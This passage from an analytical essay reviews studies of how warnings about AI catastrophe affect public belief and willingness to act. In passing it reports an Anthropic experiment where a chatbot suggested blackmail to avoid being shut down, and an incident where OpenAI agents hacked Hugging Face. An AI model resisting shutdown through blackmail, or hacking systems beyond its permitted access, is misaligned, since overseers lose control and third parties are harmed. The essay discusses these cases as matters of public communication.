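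That makes contacting representatives the best of the three. It takes little time, so it doesn't need a large chance of success to be worth doing. Wiblin says politicians take personal, effortful contact very seriously. This is plausible, but we can't infer from it how many visits it would take to change a vote on AI. There is some evidence that organised advocacy works. Qureshi credits Encode, an AI advocacy group founded by Sneha Revanur, with helping to win two state laws on the safety of advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Encode also had setbacks, and as an organisation it can negotiate over a bill for months. Its record is a better reason to support such a group than to expect much from a million separate posts.

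## Tests of messages about AI catastrophe

Wiblin advised people who worry about AI to tell their friends and representatives about their concerns. By then, researchers and campaigners had spent about three years testing how people respond to such warnings. Warnings about extinction usually make people think it is more likely, but warnings about other dangers from AI seem better at making them want to act.

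### What a warning does to beliefs

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, ran one of the earlier experiments, probably in the summer of 2023. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of three articles or a control group. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused it or people lost control of it. The fearful version covered only the dangers, the hopeful version emphasised promising work on reducing them, and the mixed version moved from one to the other.

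The fearful article raised ratings of the risk the most. Of its readers, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The hopeful article scored highest partly because its readers believed more strongly that regulation would work, and partly because they found it more credible. But people who felt more afraid also supported regulation more.

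This resembles Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that frightening messages have a greater effect when they state that the recommended action works, except that here the government would act, not the reader. Johanna warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

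Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found tentative evidence that warnings can weaken people's belief in a remedy. Their main experiment found that describing AI in human terms made little difference to people's opinions. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they also gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The change in confidence was about 37 times as probable if the articles had an effect as if they had none.

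Safety testing is one of the main measures legislators propose, so readers who conclude that AI is dangerous and that nobody can test it have lost a reason to support those proposals. But the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so some of the drop may come from the change in wording.

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, answered questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity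 rose from 50% to 70%.

People chose from broad bands, so the one-band rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

| How much people had already heard | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
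| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. People who find the idea absurd mostly don't attend such events, and in the 63-country climate experiment, doubters reacted worst to a gloomy message. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys.

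The study had no control group, and some participants may have given a higher number after the talk to be polite. Participants were also told to assume that nobody would do much to restrain AI companies, so the 70% is not a forecast of what will actually happen.

Counterarguments may reduce the effect. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a short AI-written summary, describes a survey of about 570 people by AI Impacts, a research group. When people saw arguments for AI risk without counterarguments, their estimates of the risk rose by an average of 1.3%. When counterarguments were included, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. Kestin raised objections at Harvard, but Soares was there to answer them.

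### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Hoes and Gilardi tested Sandra Wachter's complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from real issues. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three experiments with 10,800 Americans and Britons between February and June 2024. Each participant saw five news headlines about AI causing catastrophe, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or none.

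The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people's ratings of how serious those harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. In the third experiment, the largest with 4,800 people, those ratings rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The third result makes a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

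This is good evidence that a person can worry about both dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the evidence doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a regulator with ten inspectors can't have all ten checking for biased hiring software and for signs of a loss of control at the same time.

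### Which danger people will act on

Convincing people that a danger is real does not necessarily lead them to act on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Jobs ranked first, followed by children, and extinction ranked last. Extinction was last or second to last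 in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

A forced choice shows which message people prefer, but not whether any of them would work, because even someone who would sign every petition or none has to pick one. The focus groups also give some reason to doubt the winning message. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A threat that people think they can handle alone may be a poor way to start a campaign.

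Trippenbach and colleagues partly attribute the weak result for extinction to terror management theory, which recent reviews have put in doubt. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to AI. They also count *The Day After* among the films that mobilised the public, although studies of the broadcast found little sign that it did. A simpler explanation is that many people don't expect extinction to happen. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated it as less likely than present harms.

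Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a stronger test in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, the lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On the lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

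The index ranks the harms but does not show how many people each one moved. The essay reports signatures for all participants together, so readers of the extinction message may have signed nearly as often as the others or much less often. The British and American tests also gave different results for jobs, which came first in the test that did not include the environment as an option and well behind the environment in the other.

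The finding about anger suggests that the extinction messages may have lacked someone to blame. People get angry at someone, and a warning can describe the end of humanity without accusing anybody. Coxon's posts accused two companies of racing towards it. An extinction warning that names who is taking the risk might do better, but neither test compared such a warning with one that blames nobody.

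The essay also contrasts PauseAI's march of about 300 people in London with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison is unfair to the marchers, because signing a petition takes a minute and marching takes an afternoon. The petitioners also had a specific planning decision to oppose, as CND had specific missiles. People might do more about the risk of extinction if someone gave them an equally specific target.

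### Making a catastrophe believable

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, the first in late July and the second in mid-August. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show which lines they like.

The first script argued that people should fear a catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Between rounds of testing, more details came out about the OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with that story, which most participants had not heard, and reported a sizable persuasive effect.

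The firm gave no participant numbers in its summary. It also made other changes to the second script, such as admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the hack may not explain all of the difference. But the result fits Quinnipiac's finding that most Americans distrust AI leaders, and it supports Forlini's view that the hack made people more willing to listen to Coxon.

Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then telling the Hugging Face story, describing future catastrophes and proposing remedies. The remedies include government safety tests, mandatory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" She did not object to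 the remedy but lacked institutional efficacy, the belief that institutions can carry it out.

In the first round, participants supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who want only those policies may therefore not need to convince people that AI could kill everyone.

### What the tests leave out

| Test | What it measured | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
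| Johanna | Risk ratings, support for policies, intentions | A master's student |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Ratings of AI's risks and benefits | Political scientists in Zurich |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Choices between messages | Groups that want more public pressure on AI policy |
| Social Change Lab | Willingness to act, and a real petition | Researchers who advise campaigners |
| Hou and colleagues | Opinions before and after reading | University researchers |
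| Kestin and Soares | Probability estimates before and after a talk | The speaker and the man who questioned him |
| Engagious | Reactions to a script | A firm testing arguments for AI safety rules |

Nearly all of these results were measured within minutes of people reading or hearing a message. The effects of *The Day After* faded within weeks, and nobody has shown that these effects last any longer. Signing a petition is real behaviour, but doing so during a survey takes so little effort that it is weak evidence of who would visit a senator's office.

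The published results also don't show how the articles affected readers' peace of mind, such as whether they slept badly, avoided the subject afterwards or became more fatalistic about AI. Johanna asked which emotions people felt while reading, but used the answers to explain their views on risk and regulation, not to find out whether the articles had harmed them.

None of the tests isolated efficacy either. Johanna's hopeful article came closest, but it changed the tone as well as describing efforts to reduce the danger. No test made the direct comparison needed to assess plain warnings, in which everybody hears the same warning and only half also hear about a collective remedy.

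If researchers measured action by counting letters to representatives, that experiment would have to be large, because few people write such letters. Suppose that 2% of people write after a plain warning and 4% after a warning with a remedy. Researchers would need more than 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more to allow for dropouts.

Some of the testers had a stake in the results. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a request for funding, Social Change Lab's director promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately, though the request acknowledges that messages that work in an experiment may fail outside it. However, many of these campaigners care most about extinction, so they are unlikely to have wanted it to come last. Bias is more worrying at Harvard, where the result reflected well on the speaker.

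### Mobilising and informing

Campaigners have mostly tested which messages get the most people to sign petitions, write letters or march. They have less often tested which messages leave people with the most accurate idea of how likely the danger is, how far experts disagree and what might reduce it. Nobody can mark a reader's estimate of the chance of extinction right or wrong, because experts' estimates differ so much. But researchers could check whether readers know about that disagreement, or know that Hubinger's 10% was a personal judgement.

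A message can both mobilise and misinform people even if every word in it is true. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a video by Drew Spartz about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The new title brought the experiment to far more people but distorted its main finding.

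Vivid stories can raise more concern than statistics while giving readers less information about the size of the problem. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes Tabi Ward's experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, which used stories written in about 2023. Stories about one victim raised concern slightly more than stories that gave statistics. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one not based on a news report. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that publicity about a suicide linked to a chatbot can make such deaths seem more common than they are, but still recommend using real cases "regardless of how common they may be".

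The case for mobilising people starts from the fact that households cannot protect themselves from an AI catastrophe. If only governments can prevent one, and governments neglect what voters ignore, then accurate beliefs protect nobody unless people act on them. Campaigners can mobilise people without lying, because someone who sincerely worries about both jobs and extinction can talk about jobs first. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that rules introduced to protect children, such as safety testing before release and independent audits, could later help against larger dangers. They concede that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

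*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites as a precedent the British law that followed Molly Russell's death. Her father campaigned about harmful content on Instagram, and the law covered much more than the content she had seen. But the essay describes the overlap between such laws and what extinction risk requires as the least proven part of its argument.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes part of the case for informing the public in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he thinks they are wrong, but he objects to organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. He compares this with the fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies encouraged and which left people breathing dirtier air. Ng promotes AI for a living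 and wants federal law to override state limits on developing it, but his objection doesn't depend on his motives.

People who act on one danger may also get a remedy that does nothing about the other. A town that opposes a data centre because of its water use may be satisfied when the company recycles the water, but the AI trained there will be no safer. If residents later learn that the campaigners were really worried about extinction and talked about water because that message tested well, they may stop believing the campaigners about either danger. American civil defence officials similarly lost credibility by overselling advice that was partly sound.

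Whether a message should first explain the danger or win support for a remedy depends partly on how sure the speaker is of the remedy. A campaigner who knew that a ban would save everyone would lose little by skipping the explanation, but one who might be wrong about the danger or the ban needs a public that understands both well enough to object.

Engagious's recommended order of arguments avoids some of this conflict, because people hear about both catastrophe and jobs and can judge both. But it still takes listeners from a real hack to the end of humanity in a few minutes, and experts disagree about how likely one is to lead to the other.
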